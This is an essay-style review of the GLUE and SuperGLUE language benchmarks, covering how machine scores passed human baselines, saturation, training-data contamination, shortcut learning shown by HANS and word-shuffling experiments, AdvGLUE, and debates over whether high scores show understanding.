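The GPT-3 scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Most of the other scores up to January 2021 come from leaderboard results in *DeBERTa* (2020). The task scores of the last three systems come from Declerck and colleagues, and the overall scores of those systems come from CodeSOTA, an anonymous website that collects benchmark results. CodeSOTA wrongly lists BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 in its SuperGLUE history, so its figures need some care, but these three are close to what the task scores imply.

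Larger models account for much of the early progress. The smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, scored 63.3 on SuperGLUE, and the largest, with 11 billion, scored 88.9. Of the three reading tasks, ReCoRD improved most, with F1 rising from 56.3 to 94.1, while BoolQ rose from 76.4 to 91.2. Size was not the only factor, because DeBERTa overtook T5 with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### How machines passed the human score

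The *DeBERTa* paper dates the first machine score above the human score on SuperGLUE to 29 December 2020, when a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, against 89.8 for people. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, credits Google instead, because T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and DeBERTa reached 90.3 a day later. The two accounts are consistent if Endicott counted only the later DeBERTa entry, which combined several models.

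DeBERTa's overall lead over people on SuperGLUE came from BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. T5 had passed the human score on all three by October 2019, but it was behind on the other five tasks and just short overall. The DeBERTa entry of January 2021 was ahead on the same three. It led people by 9.1 points on MultiRC (averaging the two measures), 2.8 on ReCoRD and 1.4 on BoolQ. It trailed them by 4.1 on WSC, 2.5 on WiC, 1.6 on COPA, 0.7 on CB and 0.4 on RTE. Without MultiRC, people would still have had the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3.

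DeBERTa's lead over the human score, 0.1 points in December and 0.5 in January, was also within the error of that score. People answered only 100 BoolQ questions and 300 WiC questions, and these two tasks alone give the overall human score a standard error of about half a point. It is fairer to say that machines drew level with the measured human score around the turn of 2021 than that they passed it on a particular day.

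Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argued that machines had not reached the human level. They replaced the plain mean with the geometric mean, which penalises low scores more, and people came first. However, they also included the two diagnostic sets, on which people were well ahead. On the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.9 for DeBERTa and 89.1 for people. The reversal therefore comes from adding the diagnostic sets, while using the geometric mean helps the machine.

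By late 2022 machines led people on more tasks. Vega v2, the top system, was ahead on CB and RTE as well as the three reading tasks, but still trailed on COPA, WiC and WSC by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.4 points. The COPA gap means little, because people who answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly could still have a true accuracy of 97 per cent. No system in the table by Declerck and colleagues beat people on WiC, even though WiC's human score is an average of individual scores and so is not raised by voting.

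### Saturation

The best SuperGLUE score rose by more than 17 points between May and October 2019, but by one point between January 2021 and October 2022. By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning that its top scores were too close to the ceiling to separate systems. ERNIE 3.0 and Vega v2 were 0.7 points apart overall, a difference that could easily be chance on test sets of this size.

Scores on the reading tasks had levelled off even earlier. In the three years after T5, the best BoolQ score rose only from 91.2 to 92.4 and the best F1 on MultiRC from 88.1 to 89.6. Both BoolQ scores are slightly above 90 per cent, which the errors in its labels suggest is roughly the most a careful reader could score. ReCoRD scores had a little more room to rise, and Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 reached an F1 of 96.4.

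The human baselines fell in the rankings as new entries arrived. In May 2021 they were third on SuperGLUE and sixteenth on GLUE, according to Shavrina and Malykh. By 2023 they were eighth on SuperGLUE and twenty-third on GLUE.

### Models that do not train on the tasks

OpenAI tested GPT-3, its model with 175 billion parameters, on SuperGLUE under conditions closer to those of the crowdworkers, who had practised on up to 30 examples. The prompt contained 32 solved examples of each task, and the model's weights did not change. GPT-3 scored 71.8 overall, which was 18 points below the human score and about the same as BERT++, a system fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples. Other systems fine-tuned on the training sets were near the human score in 2020.

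GPT-3's results varied widely by task. Its F1 of 91.1 on ReCoRD was within a point of the human score, probably because filling a gap in a news story resembles its pre-training task. On WiC it scored 49.4, about chance level, and the team tried several phrasings of the task without success.

Scores obtained this way depend heavily on the set-up. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a few-shot BoolQ score of 55.8 for davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3, which is below the majority baseline of 62.2. OpenAI's own paper reports 76.4. The difference is even larger for COPA. Declerck and colleagues cite a score of 58.0 for ChatGPT without examples, while *Task Contamination* reports 97.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the same family, with a few examples. Declerck and colleagues set ChatGPT aside because it was "still far from human-level", but at least for COPA, the low score seems to be due more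 to the test conditions than to the model.

Three of OpenAI's successors to davinci did much better on BoolQ, with few-shot scores of 79.5, 87.1 and 88.4. If these models had not trained on BoolQ, 88.4 is close to the best one could expect, because the label errors would limit them much as they limit people.

### Whether the machines earned the word "superhuman"

Declerck and colleagues argue that researchers had no good grounds for calling these systems superhuman. One of their objections is that people answered only some of the questions the systems did: 3 per cent of BoolQ's test set, 17 per cent of RTE's and 21 per cent of WiC's. This objection has limited force because the samples were random, so they make the human score less precise but don't bias it downwards.

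The objection about effort is stronger because low effort would lower the human scores, not raise them. Low pay may have made workers careless on ReCoRD, and the pay for MultiRC is unknown. Researchers spend months tuning a system, but the workers had little training and, as far as anyone knows, little reason to try hard. ReCoRD's human score is also biased upward, because the dataset includes only queries that workers had answered correctly.

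Label errors probably favour the machines most, because a careful reader loses points on them while a trained system may have learned the annotators' habits. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "yes". For one MultiRC question, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Another passage reports that an art collector died at 81, but the labels accept "80 years old" and reject "81".

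That explanation fits consistent habits better than random slips. No reader or machine could infer from the training data that "The object's mass" is wrong and "Mass of the object" is right, unless the dataset's creators treated word order consistently. Such slips lower everyone's score and do not explain the machines' lead.

To test WiC's labels, the team asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen about six pairs of sentences. A majority disagreed with the official answer on three. For example, 17 people thought "fall" has different senses in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the dataset treats them as the same. Six pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, particularly as the team does not describe them as a random sample, but they do show that some of WiC's distinctions are matters of opinion.

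Declerck and colleagues may have overcounted the tasks on which machines beat people. Of ten tasks, including the two diagnostic sets, they count six on which the best system did better. One of the six is Winogender, the test for gender bias, where Vega v2 had a parity score of 100.0 and people had 99.3. A system that always gave the same answer would also score 100.0. On the other diagnostic set, Vega v2 had a correlation of −0.4 on a scale of 100, the same as the simple word-averaging baseline in the SuperGLUE paper. Its diagnostic answers were probably a formality. Without Vega v2's Winogender result, the best score on that test in the table is 96.1, and machines lead on five tasks.

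The main reply is that the creators of the human baselines had said the baselines were low. Nangia and Bowman put the word "conservative" in their title, and Wang and colleagues used it for their own estimates. The teams behind the record scores were also fairly careful. The T5 paper suggested that the measures for MultiRC and ReCoRD might favour machines, and Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task.

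The researchers acknowledged the problem openly, but in doing so they conceded the main point. If the human score is a conservative estimate, a system that passes it has beaten a lower bound, and people who tried harder or had better instructions might still have been ahead. Microsoft's headline said that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance", and its caveat about human-level understanding came near the end of the announcement. Declerck and colleagues don't claim that people were really better, and they say that settling the question would take new tests under equal conditions.

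### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a larger risk for GPT-3 and its successors than for BERT, because they trained on far more of the web. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left much of it in, and retraining would have been too expensive. OpenAI instead flagged every benchmark example that shared a long sequence of words with any training document (13 words for BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD), then compared GPT-3's scores on the development sets with and without the flagged examples.

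| Dataset | Share flagged | Score on flagged examples | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60% | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 59% | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | 61% | 90.3 | 88.2 |

More than half of each dataset overlapped with the training data, but on BoolQ and MultiRC the model did slightly worse on the overlapping examples than on the rest. The overlap is probably in the passages. When the team inspected three other reading datasets with even more overlap, it found the source texts in the training data but not the questions and answers. Seeing a Wikipedia paragraph in training is of limited help with a BoolQ question, since the paragraph is supplied with the question anyway.

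ReCoRD is different because its answers are in the source text, so a model that trained on the whole news article has seen the query sentence with the name in place. GPT-3 scored 2.1 points higher on the flagged queries, more than three times the standard error of the difference. It may have remembered the articles, or the flagged queries may be easier because widely copied stories are about better-known people. Either way the effect is small, as removing the flagged queries lowers the score by 1.3 points.

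OpenAI's method could overestimate the overlap between test and training data, because it searched the full collection of web text and GPT-3 trained on only part of it. It could also miss overlap, because a search for identical words would not find a paraphrased question. The unflagged examples may also differ in difficulty from the flagged ones. The evidence was more direct for Winograd schemas, because 132 of them were in the training data, in a different format.

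Labelled training examples pose a separate problem for few-shot scores. Fine-tuned systems are supposed to learn from BoolQ's 9,427 examples, but if a model has already seen them in pre-training, its few-shot score no longer shows what it can learn from a few examples. *Task Contamination* warns that language models "may not be few-shot anymore". BoolQ scores rose from 55.8 for davinci to 88.4 for a later model. That rise could reflect this kind of exposure, better training methods or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

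SuperGLUE's private test labels give BoolQ and MultiRC scores some protection against contamination, but only if the scores come from the official server. The development set labels are public, and *Task Contamination* reports a majority baseline that matches the one for BoolQ's development set, which suggests that its scores come from that set. Comparing a recent model's BoolQ score with the 2022 leaderboard therefore requires knowing which set the score comes from.

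### Where the suites are still in use

CodeSOTA describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022, when active competition ended. SuperGLUE, GLUE and BoolQ all still have smaller uses. The 2025 distributed optimisation study that left out WNLI used the other GLUE tasks to compare training methods. Inspect Evals still offers BoolQ. Epoch AI's common scale for AI models draws on SuperGLUE, because an old, easy test can help place early models that would score close to zero on newer ones.

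A suite that can no longer separate the best systems is still useful for testing small models, because they are not near the ceiling. T5's smallest version scored 77.4 on GLUE and its largest 90.3, which leaves plenty of room to see whether a compressed model has lost performance. The suite is also useful for comparing training methods on models of modest size.

GLUE's format also spread to other languages, where machines took longer to catch up. XTREME has nine tasks in 40 languages. In May 2021 its best system scored 81.1, against 93.3 for people, and in 2023 people were still eight points ahead. The human score is even rougher than SuperGLUE's, because XTREME extends results from some languages to others and assumes a figure of 97 per cent for one type of task.

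It is less clear whether the developers of the leading models still report scores on either suite. They would have little reason to, since a score in the low nineties would not distinguish a new model from the fine-tuned systems of 2022. BoolQ is easier to keep using than the whole of SuperGLUE, because anyone can run a model on its public development set without uploading predictions to a server. But its human score of 89.0 is a poor comparison for a model released today, because it comes from 100 questions in the private test set, answered in 2019 by people who had practised briefly.

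## Whether a high score shows understanding

People who cite a GLUE or SuperGLUE score may be claiming any of three things. The first is that a system scoring 90 is better at these tasks than one scoring 80. The second is that the better system will also do better on language tasks outside the suite. The third, and strongest, is that a system with a high enough score understands English. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if a system led the ranking and did well on new tasks, a critic could still deny that it understands anything.

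### What the creators of the suites claimed

Wang and colleagues built GLUE to compare systems, so they intended its scores to rank them from the start. They also hoped the scores would come close to predicting how a system would do beyond the benchmark. They contrasted people's "general, flexible, and robust" understanding with models that struggle on unfamiliar data, and they expected that a model would have to share knowledge between tasks to score well. But they did not expect scores on the hand-written diagnostic set to reflect how a system would do in applications.

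Wang and colleagues were more careful about claiming to test understanding than the suites' names suggest. SuperGLUE's first criterion was that a task should test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. But they described the suite as a measure of progress toward language understanding, which claims less than calling it a test of whether a system understands language. When the best system passed the human score on GLUE in 2019, they wrote that GLUE's larger goals were still some way off and that GLUE could no longer measure progress toward them. In effect, they accepted that a system could beat the human score and still lack much of what they had set out to measure.

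Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result of January 2021 "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) quote this line in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* as an example of how companies exaggerate what benchmark results mean in their marketing.

### The case for the benchmarks

Defenders of the suites would first point to the variety of tasks. A trick that works on film reviews helps little with pronouns or entailment, so a system that does well on all the tasks has presumably learned something about English that they share. Teams also could not train on the test answers, because the labels were private.

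The strongest evidence is about transfer. According to Wang and colleagues, the best RTE score rose from about 56 per cent at GLUE's release to 86.3 per cent in mid-2019, with the same 2,500 or so training examples. The improvement must have come largely from what models had learned in pre-training or on other tasks such as MNLI. Even Raji and colleagues, who reject the idea of a general benchmark, accept that testing whether knowledge carries over from one task to another measures a real and fairly specific kind of generality.

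Pre-training followed by fine-tuning, the method that did so well on GLUE, also improved parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), which GLUE does not test. This is good evidence that GLUE favoured a useful method, but much weaker evidence that a system scoring 91 is better than one scoring 90 when both use that method.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Variety and private labels don't help if the same superficial pattern gives the right answer in the training data and the test data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three such shortcuts in entailment:

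| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

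These assumptions are usually right in MNLI. Its training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and 2,158 of them are labeled "entailment". About half of the other 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 examples from each. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including the smaller BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment". When it was not, their accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, while random guessing would get 50. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs such as "The doctor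 saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

People found HANS fairly hard too, but they made different mistakes. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent and three linguists averaged 97. The crowdworkers did about as well when the answer was "entailment" (75 per cent) as when it wasn't (77), so the shortcuts probably don't explain their errors.

The strict shortcuts in the table are unlikely to explain models' high MNLI scores, although McCoy and colleagues suggest that shortcuts like these may. By their own counts, pairs with complete word overlap make up only 0.6 per cent of MNLI's training data, and those that the shortcut gets wrong make up less than 0.1 per cent. If the test set is similar, a model that got all of those wrong would lose less than a tenth of a point. A looser reliance on similarity between sentences could matter more, but HANS doesn't measure that. HANS does show that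 an MNLI score is almost no guide to whether a model relies on the strict shortcuts.

In the retraining experiment, the team added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4. So two versions of BERT with almost the same MNLI score differed greatly in how well they could tell who did what to whom.

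McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had learned about subjects and objects in pre-training, but that training on MNLI hadn't taught it to use this information to judge entailment. If so, the failure was due more to the training data than to a limit of the model. But the fix was partly superficial. When the team left some kinds of example out of the extra data, BERT still handled several of them, but it scored 0 per cent on passive sentences where the answer was "entailment". All the passive sentences it had seen in the extra data had the opposite label, so it had probably learned a new shortcut.

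### Sentences with the words shuffled

If a task requires a system to read a sentence, jumbling the words should ruin its performance. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on the six GLUE tasks that have two possible labels, excluding WNLI. They took development examples that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label, so accuracy started at 100 per cent and chance was 50 per cent. They then changed the word order of one sentence in each example. In a milder version, they swapped only two nouns.

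| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 94.3 |

Only the models trained on CoLA, the grammar task, dropped to chance when the words in a sentence were shuffled. Pham and colleagues estimate that at least 65 per cent of the correct labels on the other five tasks can be predicted from a shuffled sentence. They argue that a system that understood language would reject the jumbled input or do no better than chance.

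That standard seems too strict for some of the tasks. A person who saw a jumbled film review containing the word "thrilling" would also call it positive, and could often work out what a jumbled question meant. For SST-2 and QNLI, the result is better evidence of how little the tasks require than of what the models can do.

The noun swaps give stronger evidence on the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. Swapping nouns turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which has the same words but makes no sense. On MRPC, the models changed their answer for only 3.5 per cent of the examples. Half of the examples are true paraphrases, so even if every change fell in that half, the models still accepted 93 per cent of those pairs after the swap. On QQP the figure is at least 74 per cent. Some swaps preserve the meaning, but surely too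 few to account for these figures.

Sensitivity to word order does help somewhat on GLUE. When Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be more sensitive to it, scores improved on most of the tasks they tried. Results on BoolQ's contrast sets, where small edits to the question reverse the answer, suggest that models of that period were less sensitive to a question's exact wording than their scores implied.

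### AdvGLUE

The largest drops come from Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made by altering examples from five GLUE tasks to fool models. Some changes are trivial to a human reader, such as writing "foolish" as "fo01ish" or adding a random web link to a question. AdvGLUE also draws on earlier collections of hard examples that people wrote or designed.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE tasks | AdvGLUE |
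|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |

These scores are close to the worst case. The team ran automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept an altered example only if all three got it wrong. Bowman and Dahl point out that any model that makes errors would fail a test made up only of examples it gets wrong, and AdvGLUE is fairly close to such a test for BERT. ELECTRA's low score is better evidence of a shared weakness, because the team did not use ELECTRA to choose the examples.

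Valid attacks were also rare. Before any checks, the automatic attacks changed 42 to 71 per cent of a model's correct answers, depending on the task. Most of the altered texts had changed in meaning, confused human readers or failed to fool the other models. After the team removed these, the success rate fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. This lower rate understates how easily someone could attack a single model, but it suggests that small random changes to a sentence would do far less damage than the table implies.

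The human scores, from 85 to 92 per cent depending on the task, also need careful interpretation. The team kept an automatically altered example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label, then measured human accuracy by comparing a randomly chosen annotator's label with the majority label. This procedure gives a score of about 80 per cent or more regardless of the examples.

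The hand-made examples are better evidence about understanding than the typos. DeBERTa, the best model overall, got 75 per cent of the typo examples right but only 45 per cent of those from templates about negation and the order of events. In one such example, Tony and Marilyn were both executives until Marilyn became an assistant, and the model has to recognise that this answers a question about Tony's profession. The hand-made examples apparently were not filtered against BERT and RoBERTa, so selection is less likely to explain the low scores.

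The table also gives a rough check on the ranking claim. The six models form 15 pairs, and 10 of the pairs are in the same order on both tests. Four of the five reversals involve ELECTRA, which drops from first place on GLUE to fifth on the adversarial test. The GLUE ranking therefore held up fairly well for the other models, but it did not predict ELECTRA's drop.

### Why models learn shortcuts

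*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical pattern that lets a model score well without learning everything the task was meant to teach. Researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding part of the input. On a task from one dataset the survey covers, a model given only the questions scored 91 per cent, while the best ordinary model scored 93. Researchers can also test the intermediate steps. Models that correctly answered a question requiring several facts often got the simpler questions behind it wrong.

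Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied how this happens during training. They made two versions of questions from SQuAD. In the easy version, a "when" question might come with a passage with only one date, so a model can answer without reading the rest. In the hard version, the passage has several dates, and the model has to recognise a paraphrase of the question to choose between them.

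A simple reading model trained only on hard questions had an F1 of 69 on hard test questions. When 90 per cent of the training questions were the easy version, which a shortcut can answer, the F1 fell to 55. BERT also learned the easy questions faster, reaching an F1 of 90 on its training examples after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard ones. Lai and colleagues conclude that models learn the shortcut first, and that if it answers most of the training questions, training does little to make them learn anything harder.

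This suggests that shortcut learning depends heavily on the mix of examples, which fits the HANS result. It also means that a large training set can make a benchmark less informative if most of its questions are easy.

### The diagnostic set after 2019

GLUE's diagnostic set provided some of the best early evidence that the overall score overstated machines' abilities. In mid-2019 the leading system had a higher overall score than people, but Wang and colleagues put machine performance on the diagnostic set at 0.42, against 0.80 for people, on a scale where guessing scores 0. On some linguistic phenomena, models did no better than chance. The comparison with people was slightly unfair, because the 0.80 came from six language-processing researchers who labelled 100 examples, while the overall human score came from crowdworkers.

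SuperGLUE kept the examples but merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, so its scores can't be compared with those two. On the new scale, out of 100, BERT scored 23, BERT++ scored 38 and crowdworkers scored 77. In the 2023 leaderboard results that Declerck and colleagues reproduce, four of the top five systems scored between 68 and 73. The other was Vega v2, whose diagnostic answers were probably submitted only to meet a requirement. The gap between people and the best machine had shrunk from 39 points to about 4. The human score comes from a sample of only 100 examples, so chance could explain the remaining gap.

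Models had therefore overcome most of this weakness on average by 2023, but some individual phenomena may still have been difficult. The diagnostic scores rose along with the main score even though teams were not competing on them, which is a point in the benchmarks' favour.

The other results are older. The HANS scores are from 2019, the shuffling experiment from 2020 and the AdvGLUE scores from 2021, and nearly all the models had been fine-tuned on a single GLUE task. These results are poor evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable and are unlikely to confuse the doctor who paid with the actor who was paid. But a perfect score on HANS would be weaker evidence of understanding now than in 2019, because its examples have been public for years and McCoy and colleagues showed that training on similar ones is enough to do well. AdvGLUE would be a better test in this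 respect because its test set is private.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

In 2020, Bender and Koller published an argument that applies to any system that learns only from text, so better models could not overturn it as easily as they can overturn experimental results like these. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises it. An intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable that two people on land use to send each other messages. It learns the patterns well enough to send messages of its own, and the people believe that a human wrote them. But it has no access to anything the messages are about. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages and that more complicated questions would reveal this. By analogy, they argue, a language model trained only on text doesn't understand what it reads.

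*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) explains that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside language. Their argument depends on this definition, since someone who sees only the forms has no access to what the speaker intends and can't learn it.

The octopus argument is partly a definition and partly a prediction. If understanding requires a connection to things outside language, a text-only system lacks it by definition, whatever its SuperGLUE score. The prediction is that hard questions will expose the octopus, and anyone can test this by asking a text-only system hard questions. Each time such a system handles a harder kind of question, the prediction becomes less plausible, but the definition is unaffected.

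Some reply that the difference between machines and people is mostly a matter of scale, so larger models of the same kind will close it. This answers the prediction but not the definition. Others accept the definition but deny that it applies to the many newer models that also learn from images, which gives them at least some access to the world outside language. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the octopus story, as a test, has drawbacks like those of the Turing test. For example, it sets no specific conditions for the two speakers, so the result could depend on what they happened to ask. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) discusses the octopus in a mathematical analysis of what a learner can get from text alone.

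The octopus in the thought experiment from "Climbing towards NLU" learns only from the messages it intercepts, while the systems on the GLUE leaderboard are also fine-tuned on thousands of human judgements about which sentences follow from which. It isn't obvious whether these labels connect text to meaning or are just more text.

Wang and colleagues wrote that entailment can test the skills involved in "(ungrounded) sentence understanding", meaning understanding without a connection to the physical world. Bender and Koller would probably object to calling that understanding, but they would be disagreeing about the word, not about what GLUE measures.

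### Whether any set of tasks can be general

Raji and colleagues, who include Bender, object to general benchmarks even for systems with access to more than text. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a benchmark cannot contain "language understanding" either, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place.

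Raji and colleagues also criticise the choice of tasks. They argue that a real test of general ability would start from a theory of what that ability is, but other researchers proposed these tasks, which then passed practical checks. (Raji and colleagues attribute the 30 proposals to GLUE, though the proposals were for SuperGLUE.) They add that the suites mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Someone who knows how "not" works can use it in any text, but facts about the world are endless, so a good score on one sample of facts is little evidence of a good score on the next.

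The finite size of a benchmark is a weaker objection than the way its tasks were selected. A poll of 1,000 voters is also finite, but it can represent a whole country because the pollster knows who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a list of all language tasks, and the SuperGLUE team did not choose at random from the proposals it had. SuperGLUE's error margins therefore apply only to its eight tasks, not to language in general.

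This weakens the prediction claim more than the ranking claim. Raji and colleagues accept that the suites can show whether a system generalises across the tasks they include. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as error analysis and systematic sets of test cases. These methods would help researchers understand an individual system better, but wouldn't give them a simple way to compare large numbers of systems.

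### Four conditions for a sound benchmark

Bowman and Dahl want to repair benchmarks instead of replacing them. They set four conditions:

- Validity: a system that does well on the benchmark is reliably good at the task in the kind of text the benchmark covers.
- Reliable labels: the test has few errors, and its creators have dealt with examples on which careful people disagree. For instance, does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"?
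- Statistical power: the test is large and hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- Bias: the benchmark can reveal harmful social biases and does not reward them.

Bowman and Dahl believed in 2021 that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria. SuperGLUE has trouble with each. Shortcuts in its data make its scores less valid as a measure of understanding, label errors make its annotations less reliable, and small test sets make it harder to detect real differences between models. On bias, the fourth criterion, SuperGLUE requires every team to submit answers to Winogender, its gender-bias test, but Bowman and Dahl found that most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the Winogender score.

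Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because every way of collecting examples has a drawback. The table matches their doubts to parts of the two suites:

| Source of examples | Part of the suites | Bowman and Dahl's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people really asked | BoolQ | Users ask only what they expect the product to answer |
| Experts | Diagnostic set | Experts favour phenomena they already study |
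| Crowdworkers | MultiRC | Workers tend to write repetitive, easy examples |
| Filtering against a model | ReCoRD | The filter can remove skills that the model already has |

A suite that mixes all four at least avoids depending on just one of these biases. This is a better argument for SuperGLUE's variety than the number of tasks, and Wang and colleagues could have emphasized it more. But averaging the scores doesn't cancel out the drawbacks, because a system that exploits a pattern in BoolQ still gains points, however good ReCoRD is.

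Bowman and Dahl doubt the value of adversarial filtering, but they are open to supplementing an ordinary benchmark with occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems. These contests would compare how hard each system is to fool, whereas AdvGLUE compares systems on examples that had already fooled some of them.

### Construct validity, and tests that work for people

These are all questions about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of language-model benchmarks, distinguishes several aspects of construct validity, including face validity (whether the test looks right) and content validity (whether it covers everything important about the quality). SuperGLUE has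 fairly good face validity, since its tasks plainly involve reading, but weaker content validity, because it requires no conversation or writing.

Other aspects depend on how scores relate to one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two main ones. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A simple statistical model makes this precise:

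score = *a* + *λ* × ability + error

Each system has a single unobserved ability, while *a* and *λ* depend on the test. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with the same ability and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A much lower correlation would suggest that the tests measure different things.

Recent benchmarks seem to pass the first check more easily than the second. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tests are meant to measure different abilities. Much of what each benchmark measures may therefore be general capability. If this is also true of SuperGLUE, its score is informative about a system, but not specifically about the system's language ability.

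Correlations between tests also don't show what the tests have in common. Scores on two entailment tests could correlate perfectly because the same shortcut works on both. To tell whether the shortcut or the intended ability explains the scores, researchers would need a test like HANS, where the two lead to different answers.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, reports that language models can correctly answer what it calls "keystone questions" without really grasping the concept being tested. These are questions that a person could almost certainly not answer without understanding the concept. For example, someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. If so, a model and a person with the same test score may differ in what else they can do, and a comparison with a human baseline would not reveal the difference.

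Many students can also recite a rule and then misapply it, so the difference between models and people may be one of degree. A model that explains a concept well but uses it badly has still learned something, and "understands" may be too blunt a word for it. These points make it less clear that people always pass the stricter test of using a concept correctly as well as explaining it, but they don't show that a good score implies understanding.

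### What would settle each claim

The ranking claim is the easiest to test. Bowman and Dahl argue that if a benchmark is valid, any clear improvement on it should also appear on other sound data for the same task and kind of text. Researchers could collect new BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD questions by the original methods, without using any model to select them, and run the old systems again. The claim would fail if many systems that were originally several points apart changed places by more than chance allows. AdvGLUE is unsuitable for this test because its creators selected most of its examples for being misleading.

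To test whether SuperGLUE scores predict performance on other language tasks, researchers would have to choose new tasks before seeing any results on them. They should also test a simpler predictor, such as a model's size or its score on one unrelated benchmark. If the simpler predictor worked just as well, SuperGLUE would be measuring general capability and its choice of tasks would hardly matter. The success of pre-training outside GLUE suggests that SuperGLUE scores would have some predictive value, at least for systems whose scores are far apart.

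Whether a high score shows understanding depends on what counts as understanding. If it means using language correctly wherever a competent reader would, experiments can refute the claim that a system understands. In 2019, BERT's failure on HANS refuted it for simple facts about who did what. A system would be a good candidate for understanding if, on unpublished examples, it answered correctly when shortcuts fail, gave consistent answers when only the wording changed, and could apply the concepts it explained. Each success would make the claim more plausible without proving it, since the system might fail the next test.

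If understanding also requires a connection to the world outside language, a text-only test is the wrong way to measure it. Judging it would require evidence about how the system learned and what its words connect to, and two systems with the same SuperGLUE score could differ on both.
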